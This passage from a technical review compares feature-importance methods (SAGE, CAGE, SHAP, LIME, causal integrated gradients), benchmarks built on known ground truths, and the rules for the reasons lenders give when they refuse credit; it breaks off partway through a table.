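The concession also applies to linear regression, which learns from correlations and never receives the causal graph. CAGE uses only the model's outputs and the graph, so apart from sampling error, a regression and a network get different scores only if they compute different functions.

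The network may have fitted the data less well, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the artificial datasets. Or it may have fitted the data well but behaved erratically on the unrealistic inputs that CAGE creates when it sets $X_2$ and draws $X_1$ and $X_3$ at random.

CAGE's scores do respond to the model, which counts in its favour. A model of the second dataset that predicted $3X_1 + 3X_3$ and ignored $X_2$ would get causal scores of 9, 0 and 36. The score of 0 would correctly show that the model doesn't use $X_2$. CAGE would give this score because $X_2$ causes neither of the other features. An ignored feature gets credit only if it affects features that the model uses, or if the analyst assumes that it does.

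### The Alzheimer's data

Breuer and colleagues also applied CAGE to records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large study of how the disease progresses. After cleaning the data, they had 1,500 cases with the seven features described above. They trained a five-layer neural network and a 200-tree random forest to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's disease, using three-quarters of the cases. The network classified 85 per cent of the remaining cases correctly, and the forest 88 per cent.

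In another sample from the same study, 23 per cent of the 1,008 people had Alzheimer's disease. If the proportion was similar here, always answering "no" would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. The models had therefore learned something, though perhaps less than their accuracy suggests.

That other sample and the causal graph both come from Shen, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms*. They built the graph from the medical literature as a "gold standard" for testing programs that infer causes from data. In it, age and APOE4 affect amyloid beta, amyloid beta affects FDG and tau, and FDG and tau affect the diagnosis. Education affects the diagnosis directly.

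Shen and colleagues are highly confident in the graph but acknowledge gaps. They left out weaker influences such as sex, and they think amyloid beta may also affect the diagnosis directly. Breuer and colleagues are more cautious and say unobserved common causes are possible.

Converting the graph into three groups loses more information. The original graph has no arrow from education to tau, but the sampling formula lets tau vary with everything in the earlier groups. If education and tau are related for a non-causal reason, such as how the study recruited people, CAGE treats the relation as an effect of education.

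The results for CAGE and SAGE differed only slightly. FDG and tau lost more importance than the other features under CAGE, but credit did not concentrate on the root causes as it had with the artificial data. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned the causal structure, or that the three groups left out too much of it. They also mention that the causal effects in these data were very weak.

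The losses for FDG and tau are weak evidence for CAGE. Its sampling rule tends to move credit from effects to their causes, so the losses may show only that the program follows the rule. Nobody knows how much the two models relied on each feature, and a graph of the disease doesn't show this. According to Shen and colleagues, FDG and tau are stronger predictors of the diagnosis than amyloid beta, so a good model may well rely on them heavily. If it does, lower scores could make the explanation less faithful. A neurologist might also find it less intuitive.

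### The tests that would have supported the claims

The claim about faithfulness requires comparing the explanations with the models, which the paper doesn't do. This comparison would have been simple for the linear models, because their coefficients are known. For example, shuffling the $X_1$ column in the third dataset would have shown that the model doesn't use $X_1$.

Someone who thinks faithfulness should include causal effects between features could run a different test. Since the SCMs are known, they could set some features, generate the others from the equations, pass the results to the model, and compare the fall in loss with the sum of the set features' scores. This test would favour CAGE, whose scores come from the same comparisons, but it could have revealed the problem with $X_2$. Setting $X_2$ alone reduces the loss by 44 out of 49, but its CAGE score is 24 and its asymmetric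 score is 4.

Breuer and colleagues instead judge the scores mainly by how well they fit the causal structure of the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does something similar with more precision. Its main benchmark generates random causal graphs and measures how well the ranking of the scores agrees with the true causal effects. The paper calculates its own method's scores from the SCM's true equations, so that errors in a fitted model don't affect the result. The benchmark therefore tests whether the scores are accurate about the data, not about a trained model.

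The claim about intuitiveness is based on psychological theory, since the paper has no user study. Breuer and colleagues cite Spellman's hypothesis about causal chains, which takes events in the order they happened, as asymmetric values do. For the second dataset, this hypothesis would favour giving $X_2$ about 4 of the 49 points, while CAGE's definition gives it 24. The theory they cite therefore supports a different method from the one they define.

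A small experiment could help decide between the two methods. Researchers could repeat Lundberg and Lee's credit-sharing test with a story in which two causes produce a third and all three affect the outcome. The methods give the third cause such different shares that a few dozen answers might show which method people prefer.

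## What have other tests with known answers found?

The CAGE experiments never compared explanations with models whose workings the researchers knew, but several other groups have. Most of them tested local explanations, so their results apply to global scores mainly through SHAP, whose local values analysts average into global rankings. No method does best in every test, and much of the disagreement arises because the tests define the right answer differently.

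### One dataset, two opposite rankings

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 formulas to use as models. Each is a sum of separate terms, some of which combine several features. They explained these models with SHAP, LIME and three other methods, including SHAPR, a version of SHAP with conditional removal. The known answer in their test is a fact about the model, namely how much each term adds to a single prediction.

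Every method's explanations became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions, and Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail. SHAP's explanations remained the most accurate. LIME failed to explain many of the harder formulas at all, which made it appear to improve as features were added.

SHAP probably fails this test for computational reasons. If a model contains the term $x_1x_2$, the test adds up a method's scores for the two features and compares the sum with the term. Exact SHAP values with marginal removal would always pass. Features outside a group of connected terms can't change those terms, so the scores of the features inside add up to exactly the group's value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximating the values, and more computing time could reduce them.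 The test also can't show whether a method divides $x_1x_2$ sensibly between the two features, because it compares only the sum of their scores.

For the open-source benchmark *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) chose a different ground truth about the model. They trained logistic regressions on real data and treated the coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Both groups used HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, but got opposite results.

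| Model trained on HELOC | Measure | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model (Carmichael and Scheirer) | Error, low is good | **0.003** | 0.949 |
| Additive neural network (Carmichael and Scheirer) | Error, low is good | **0.001** | 0.193 |
| Logistic regression (Agarwal and colleagues) | Rank correlation with the truth, high is good | 0.291 | **0.946** |

The tests differ in their models, but even more in their answer keys. Suppose a model predicts $3x_1 + x_2$, and in the case being explained, $x_1$ is average and $x_2$ is 2 above average. SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 2, which correctly divides the prediction's distance from the average. An answer key based on the coefficients ranks $x_1$ first in every case. Gradients scored a perfect 1.000 in the logistic regression test, which was guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients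 multiplied by a positive number.

Carmichael and Scheirer object to earlier studies that treated coefficients as exact contributions, and they seem right about SHAP. SHAP's 0.291 shows that it doesn't measure sensitivity, which it was never meant to measure. Agarwal and colleagues also made slight changes to the top-ranked features. The predicted probability moved by 0.045 for SHAP's top features and 0.076 for LIME's, but this is also a test of sensitivity.

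### What happens when the features are correlated

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, present XAI-Bench, which tests local explanations on data with adjustable correlation. They know the features' distribution, so they can fill in missing values correctly and calculate a trained model's exact Shapley values with conditional removal. The correct answers therefore reflect both the model and the dependence between its features. These are some of their results for a neural network when every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5.

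| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Correlation with the effect of removing each feature alone | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | **0.930** | **0.799** | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE, which fits local linear models | 0.530 | 0.478 | **0.019** |
| breakDown, which removes features greedily | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
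| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.114 |

SHAPR beats SHAP here, but it lost on both real datasets where Carmichael and Scheirer compared the two. For an additive model of Boston house prices, for instance, SHAPR's error was 0.111 and SHAP's was 0.001. We would expect this reversal from the answer keys, because an additive model's own terms match marginal removal, while the XAI-Bench key uses conditional removal. XAI-Bench also offers marginal versions of its measures, and SHAP would probably win on those.

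Most methods did worse on the second measure as the correlation rose. At 0.99, LIME's score had fallen by up to 90 per cent. This needn't mean that LIME described the model worse. With conditional removal, the effect of removing a feature depends on how far its value is from what the other features predict, and LIME isn't designed to measure that.

Agarwal and colleagues deliberately avoid correlated features in their own artificial data, because a model might use a correlated feature instead of the planted one, and a key based on the data would then be wrong for that model. Their generator produces well-separated clusters of points. Within each cluster the features are independent, and a random selection of them determines the label. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the planted rule, so the truth about the data is also the truth about the model. (The features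 are independent only within a cluster, since each one also helps to show which cluster a point belongs to.)

Using independent features solves the problem of a wrong answer key, but the removal rules agree on such features, so the test can't help anyone choose between SAGE and CAGE.

### Hand-built networks and removed parts

Zhang and colleagues tested local explanations of networks whose weights they had set themselves, so the known answers describe the networks. To pass, a method had to score at least 0.5 on a measure combining precision (the share of credit that goes to pixels the network uses) and recall (the share of those pixels that get credit).

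Whether some methods passed depended on their settings. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from a baseline image to the real one, passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. It failed with black, a common default that differs from that grey by only 20 steps out of 255 in each colour channel. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the predicted class from those that counted against it.

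Zhang and colleagues also used the known answers to check three common tests of faithfulness. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a group of pixels match the effect of removing the group. They compared each test's ranking of explanation methods with the true ranking.

| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts unpredictably to them |
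|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The numbers are rank correlations, so insertion was no better than a random ranking for the second network. These tests also give trained networks unfamiliar inputs, and nobody controls how the networks react. The correlations are direct evidence that a popular test can pick the wrong method, although they come from one kind of artificial network.

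Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on trained models, again comparing local explanations with a truth about the model, namely how its output changes when part of the input is removed or slightly reduced. The scores below measure overlap with the true importance, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, counts as two of the nine methods, and the table shows the better one.

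| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Three-feature table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | **0.980** |
| Integrated gradients | **0.380** | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | **0.522** | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP | – | 0.424 | – |

They conclude that no method does well on every kind of data. Here too, the best result depends heavily on how the answer key is defined. The key for the table measures the effect of a tiny change in one feature, which is almost the definition of a gradient. KernelSHAP instead compares each input with a baseline of zeros. Its result of 0.601 probably reflects this difference more than limited computation, since three features give only eight subsets to try.

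Computation may matter more for the silhouettes, where KernelSHAP had 25 samples per image and LIME had 1,500. LIME came last there on overlap but first, with 0.932, on a second measure of whether relevant pixels score higher than others. Gradients scored 0.500 on that measure, the same as chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separates the bird from the background well but doesn't give the right amounts of credit to the bird's parts.

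### What would a test of global scores use as its key?

SAGE could be tested against Shapley effects, which are global scores that divide the variance of a model's output among its features. The value of a set of features $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\big)$. SAGE values and Shapley effects are identical when the loss is squared error, removal is conditional, and the model equals the true average of $Y$ for every input. In a simulation with that loss and model, any gap between the two would come from estimation error or from the marginal removal in SAGE's usual algorithm.

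We can calculate the second kind of gap. Suppose that $f = X_1$ is the right model, that both features have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. The Shapley effects are

$$\phi_1 = 1 - \tfrac12\rho^2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\rho^2.$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the model ignores the second, the Shapley effects are 0.595 and 0.405, while SAGE with marginal removal gives 1 and 0 at any correlation. A benchmark that used Shapley effects as the correct answers would penalize SAGE's algorithm for giving the ignored feature no credit.

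Shapley effects and SAGE values also differ when the model is wrong. If the target is $X_1$ and the model predicts $2X_1$, the total Shapley effect is 4, because the output varies a great deal. The total SAGE value is 0, because the model's errors are as large as those from always predicting the mean. Both totals are correct, since Shapley effects measure variation in the model's output and SAGE values measure its accuracy. A global benchmark would need a stated target, either output or accuracy, before a mismatch could count as a lack of faithfulness.

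### Do causal methods recover causal effects?

*Causal Integrated Gradients* presents CIG, a method that works like integrated gradients but lets a change in one feature also change the features it causes. The paper's main benchmark trains a linear model on data from random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. For each prediction, the correct answer is how much the model's output would change if someone set a feature's value in the simulated world. The correct answer therefore depends on both the model and the causal graph, and the scores are local.

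For features with no causes of their own, CIG ranked the effects almost perfectly, and the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues came close. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The causal methods had the advantage of using the simulation's true equations, but CIG's results hardly changed when the researchers gave it only the graph and had it learn the equations.

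This is good evidence that causal removal finds causal effects on a prediction, but not that it shows which inputs a model uses. In the paper's example, a model uses two features equally, and the first completely determines the second. CIG gives the second feature a score of zero, which the paper calls correct. The paper describes CIG as true to the data rather than to the model, and not meant for debugging.

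In a second benchmark in the paper, the known answer is a global fact about the data. A program simulated developing cells, and a neural network predicted each cell's stage of development from the activity of roughly 2,400 genes. The right answers are the regulator genes that drive the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, CIG scored 97.8. The researchers then damaged the part of the causal graph that contains these genes.

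| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Removing arrows did little harm until most were gone, but reversing a quarter of them lowered the score by about 19 points. Extra arrows did almost no harm, and the paper suggests this is because the program finds no relation between the two genes that an extra arrow connects and learns to ignore it. Extra arrows may do more harm with real data, because an analyst is most likely to draw a false arrow between features that are correlated, such as umbrellas and rain, and the program would then find a strong relation.

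Leaving out a variable can be worse. In a separate check on the artificial data, the typical error in CIG's indirect effects rose from just under 30 per cent with all the variables in the graph to between 70 and 80 per cent when one of a feature's two causes was missing. These figures don't apply directly to CAGE, which uses causal knowledge differently, but CAGE also depends on the direction of the arrows and on which variables the analyst includes.

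The paper's last experiment uses real cells, some treated with interferon, a protein that activates immune defences. CIG ranked the regulators of the response higher than DeepSHAP did, but DeepSHAP was better at finding genes whose activity had changed. Such genes made up 96 to 100 per cent of DeepSHAP's top 25, depending on the cell type, compared with 49 to 61 per cent of CIG's. The paper's explanation is that regulators often act without changing much themselves. Which method scores better therefore depends on which known genes count as correct, and neither set of known genes shows what the network relied on.

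### How far do the results carry over to real models?

Liu and colleagues say there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real data, and they tried to narrow it by imitating a real dataset on wine quality. They generated normally distributed features with the same covariances as the real ones and labelled each artificial wine according to similar real wines. Each feature's distribution was fairly close to the real one, but comparing features one at a time can't show whether they depend on one another as the real ones do.

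The results changed with the data and model. In the neural-network test described earlier, SHAPR also came first on a measure that retrains the model after removing important features. On the imitation wine data, with a decision tree as the model, it came last on the same measure, scoring 0.549, below the 0.698 for random scores. A ranking of methods from one generator may therefore not hold for another, let alone for a real dataset.

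A method's failures on these tests may carry over to other models better than its successes. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on their test models shouldn't be expected to work on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. This is reasonable when the method itself is at fault, but less convincing when the failure comes from a setting that a user could change, such as the number of samples or the baseline colour.

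Users of real models don't know the correct explanation, but they can check whether an explanation's scores add up to the model's prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer tested whether methods that pass this check are also more faithful. The rank correlation between the check and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across their real datasets, so the check is a good guide to faithfulness on some datasets but almost useless on others.

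### When equally accurate models need different answers

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to comparing explanations with a single ideal answer. Because of the Rashomon effect, equally accurate models can need different explanations. A benchmark with one correct explanation for all of them rewards methods that ignore their differences, although explanations could help people choose between the models.

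In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree and a random forest on each of 24 artificial datasets. In half of the datasets, only the first of two features determines the label. When the labels contained no errors, both models were 100 per cent accurate, but their built-in global importance scores differed.

| Correlation between features | Tree: first, second feature | Forest: first, second feature |
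|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

Ayad and colleagues evaluated local explanations of the trees against importances based on the data. They assigned the first feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance equal to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, an explanation was therefore expected to give the second feature an importance of 0.9. But the tree doesn't use that feature, so a faithful explanation would receive a lower score.

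The objection is much weaker against tests that work out a separate key for each model, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do. Rawal and colleagues extend the objection to keys made of a linear model's coefficients, which change with the model. They compare a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 to one with 0.5 and 0.3. Measures based only on the order and sign of the scores accept the same explanations for both. But that is a fault of those measures, since the cosine distance that Carmichael and Scheirer use separates the two models, though only by 0.009.

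Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation. It tries to predict the model's output from only the features that an explanation ranks highest, using the most similar cases in the data. In their experiments, it detected every attempt to hide a model's use of a protected attribute from explanation methods.

AXE would still not identify the right explanation of the umbrella model. Rain and umbrellas each predict that model's output perfectly, so an explanation naming either would get a perfect score. The problem comes from two of the principles behind AXE. Models that work differently must get different explanations, and models that behave alike on realistic inputs must get similar ones. A model that uses rain and a model that uses umbrellas work differently but always give the same output on realistic inputs, so no test can satisfy both principles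 for this pair.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) goes further than any benchmark by proving that some methods can fail whatever the data. The theorems apply to local methods that meet two of the conditions behind Shapley's rule, efficiency (the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline) and linearity (adding two models adds their scores). SHAP and integrated gradients meet both. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, using these scores to infer how a model behaves near a given input may be no better than guessing.

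For example, suppose rainfall $r$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 millimetres. One model predicts a bus delay of $r$ minutes, a second predicts $10 - r$ minutes, and a third always predicts 5 minutes. On a day with 5 millimetres of rain, all three predict 5 minutes, which is also each model's average prediction, so SHAP gives rainfall a score of 0 for all three. Yet slightly more rain would raise the first model's prediction, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged.

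The theorems show what can happen with some model in a flexible class, but not how often it happens with trained models. They don't cover restricted classes such as linear models, where the coefficient can be calculated from a SHAP value and the feature's distance from its average. They also don't cover gradients, which don't have to sum to a particular value.

The theorems also leave most questions about global scores open. The mean absolute SHAP value of rainfall is 2.5 minutes for the first two models and 0 for the third, so it correctly identifies the model that ignores rain. It can't show the direction of the effect, but global importance scores aren't meant to. Another reason the theorems don't cover SAGE and CAGE is that their scores don't add up across models. In the earlier example, doubling a perfect model's predictions reduced its SAGE total from 1 to 0.

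Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the rainfall models, two predictions for slightly different amounts of rain would be enough. Shuffling a column applies the same approach to the global question of whether the model uses that column at all.

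## Which criterion should decide for which use?

People want different things from importance scores, so they may need different methods. Chen and colleagues argue that no removal rule is right in general. They recommend marginal removal for scores that are "true to the model" and conditional removal for scores that are "true to the data". They think the first need is more common, because most people who use explanation methods want to explain a model. They support their view with one experiment on loans and another on genes.

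### The loan experiment

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a website where people lend to one another. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once with marginal removal and once with conditional removal. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order, and recorded the drop in the predicted log odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The marginal order lowered the log odds much faster than the conditional order.

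Suppose a model's log odds rise by 1 for each unit of debt and by 0.4 for each late payment. The model does not use the number of credit cards, which has a correlation of 0.9 with debt. All three features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and late payments are independent of the other two. An applicant is one unit above average on every feature.

| Feature | Marginal score | Conditional score | Fall in log odds when set to average |
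|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Credit cards | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two changes in the marginal order lower the log odds by 1.4. The first two in the conditional order lower them by only 1, because the second change is to credit cards.

The marginal scores equal the falls in the last column, as they do for every logistic regression, because its log odds are a weighted sum of the features. No order can therefore beat the marginal one, as long as the ranking starts with the most harmful feature. Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The experiment shows how much the choice between marginal and conditional removal matters on real data, but conditional removal could not have done better.

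The test also changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, which applicants can rarely do. Nobody can change their age to the average, and paying off a debt may change several features at once. To decide what to do, an applicant needs to know how those other features would respond, which is a causal question. Even then, lowering the predicted risk may not lower the real risk. Haufe and colleagues warn that people who use explanations to choose interventions usually assume that the prediction and the real outcome change together, but a model may rely on symptoms of a problem, and removing a symptom doesn't remove its cause.

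### The gene experiment

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. They ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value and counted how many of the 40 were near the top. At every position in the list, the ranking from conditional removal had included more of the 40 genes than the ranking from marginal removal.

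This measure also favours the method that scores best on it, but less strongly. Marginal removal gives a score of zero to every gene that the Lasso drops, so it cannot recover a true gene that the model has replaced with a correlated one. Conditional removal can, but it also gives importance to genes that are merely correlated with the true ones, and these take up places in the ranking.

Suppose that each of the 40 true genes had a perfect copy, and the Lasso kept one gene from each pair at random. The marginal ranking would put the 40 kept genes first, and about 20 of them would be true. The conditional ranking would give both genes in a pair the same score, so its top 40 places would contain 20 pairs, and therefore 20 true genes. It would find more true genes than the marginal ranking only after place 40, and would include all 40 by place 80. Its lead near the top of the real list was therefore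 not guaranteed, although its lead further down is much less surprising.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear regression that spreads its weight over correlated features. With this model, marginal removal recovered about as many true genes as conditional removal had with the Lasso. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Choosing such a model is therefore a much quicker way to spread credit among related genes than using conditional removal.

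The two experiments illustrate the thesis more than they test it. Each uses a measure that fits the purpose Chen and colleagues had already assigned to it, so the argument depends on whether they are right about what applicants and biologists need.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the law partly settles what loan applicants need. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, a creditor who refuses credit has had to give the applicant an adverse action notice that states the principal reasons or explains how to get them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation under the Act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

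The interpretation puts faithfulness ahead of intuitiveness. A creditor must disclose the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The reasons must also relate only to factors the scoring system uses. This counts strongly against conditional removal, which in the earlier example could lead a bank to name credit cards as a reason even though its model doesn't use them. Causal and asymmetric scores can lead to the same mistake.

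The CFPB also published two circulars on these notices, one about decisions by complex algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation.

The rules allow different methods of identifying principal reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A creditor can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

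Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log odds among the factors, and those with the largest shares become the stated reasons. A removed factor takes the reference profile's values, so this is marginal removal with a single background row. In one example, the length of the applicant's credit history accounted for about 60 per cent of the difference and recent credit inquiries for about 31 per cent.

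Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose justifies a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should help people see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

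Even when the reference group is drawn from people who only just passed, the choice of people can change the leading reason for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses simulated credit records to compare each refused applicant with 50 such people, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent.

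They describe in detail one applicant, chosen because the change was especially large. The applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The table shows contributions to the gap in log odds.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | **1.14** |
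| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, so late payments explained less of the gap. The group used only 27 per cent of its revolving credit on average, so its credit use explained more of it. Both explanations are faithful to the same model, and both use people near the standard for approval. The bank has to decide who counts as a fair comparison to choose between them.

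Sudjianto and Burakov also calculated how much each part of this applicant's record changed the true log odds of default, given the rest of the record. Late payments added 2.01 and revolving credit added 1.05. A risk analyst might therefore consider late payments the more important warning, whichever group the bank used. But these figures describe the simulated population rather than the bank's score, and Sudjianto and Burakov stress that they are not reasons for an adverse action notice.

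Shanklin and colleagues think the treatment of joint effects is also an open choice. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
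| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that listed two reasons, chosen by Shapley share, would name late payments and inquiries. The applicant would have no reason to check the credit use figure for errors, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the model instead adds 4 if *either* credit history or credit use is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one doesn't change the model's output, so both factors would be rated zero. The Shapley shares would still be 2 and 2, so the applicant couldn't tell from them whether one correction is enough. Neither the official interpretation nor Shanklin and colleagues offer a rule for such cases.

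All these explanations are local, and a global list would be a poor substitute. In the simulation, late payments were the leading reason for 57 per cent of refused applicants, so a bank that gave them all the top feature overall would give the other 43 per cent the wrong leading reason.

### Debugging a model and auditing it for bias

A developer looking for faults needs to know what the model does, however strange it seems. If umbrellas top the list of important features for a bus company's lateness model, that odd result is useful because it shows that the model would fail if a shop gave away free umbrellas in dry weather. The developer would see this problem in marginal scores but not in asymmetric scores, even though the latter are more intuitive.

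Expectations still help, because a developer without any would not notice that umbrellas are a strange choice. But a surprising score may mean that the model has learned a real pattern that nobody knew about, and Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation because it surprises them. A surprising score is worth investigating, for example by changing the column's values and checking whether the predictions change.

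Someone can know that a model uses a feature without knowing why. A doctor may want to know whether the feature reflects the disease or only how a hospital collected the data. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects decisions. Haufe and colleagues argue that a single explanation can't answer both questions, and that each requires information about how the data arose as well as about the model.

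Bias audits also depend on what the auditor means by bias. Marginal scores are relevant to individual fairness, and conditional scores to demographic parity. Raskutti and colleagues also include equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome, and counterfactual fairness, which concerns causal effects, but neither score tests for these.

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact, the statistical analysis of unequal outcomes, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act still bans disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A marginal score is relevant to this ban, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a lender complied, since the lender could have deliberately chosen another feature as a stand-in for the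 protected characteristic. An auditor who cares about unequal outcomes can compare the predictions for different groups directly, without importance scores.

### When the model is only a means

Scientists often train a model to learn about the world rather than about the model itself. Ewald and colleagues wrote their guide for this use. A feature-importance list can be perfectly faithful to one model and still have little scientific value if another, equally accurate model relies on different features.

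Chen and colleagues' distinction between model and data is too simple here. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, separates three targets: a particular trained model, the procedure that trains it, and the process that generates the data. Suppose a Lasso keeps one gene in one sample of patients and a closely related gene in the next. The marginal scores are correct for each model. Retraining on many samples would show that the procedure chooses each gene about half the time. Neither the scores nor the retraining would show which gene affects the disease.

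"True to the data" can also mean several things. Conditional removal gives credit to suppressor variables, which helps a scientist deciding which instruments to keep but misleads one looking for signs of a disease. A scientist looking for a treatment needs causes, and a gene whose activity changes *because* of the disease may be an excellent sign of it but a useless drug target.

Causal removal doesn't necessarily find treatments either, because suppressing a symptom can lower a model's predictions without making the patient healthier. Choosing a treatment requires studying its effect on the disease itself.

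Intuitiveness is a poor criterion for discovery because a real discovery may contradict what experts believe. Haufe and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that people adapt their beliefs to a wrong explanation and then judge later explanations by those beliefs. Prior knowledge can help scientists decide which results to check first, but they need new data or an experiment to check them.

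### Should one standard hold for every use?

Some researchers reject the idea that the right method depends on the purpose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) argues that explaining a model is always a causal task, because we want to know how the model produced its prediction. On this view, marginal removal is sound and conditional removal is not. Marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs, but Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly solve.

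Rozenfeld's main argument concerns two correlated features. If $v$ is the value function with conditional removal, the score of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The two brackets give the feature's asymmetric score, first if it causes the other feature and then if the other feature causes it. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal introduces a spurious causal link in each direction and averages the results, and so treats correlation as causation.

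The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With two features, every Shapley value is the average of a feature's contributions in the two possible orders. We can interpret a conditional score as the change in the prediction we expect when we learn a feature's value, which doesn't require either feature to cause the other. Rozenfeld has a stronger case that a conditional score misdescribes how the model calculates its output. Janzing and colleagues make the same point without claiming that conditional removal invents causal links between features.

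Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes need different explanations, but want their association requirement to hold for all the purposes they discuss. That requirement conflicts with the marginal standard.

| Feature | Marginal removal as the standard | Association with the target as a requirement |
|---|---|---|
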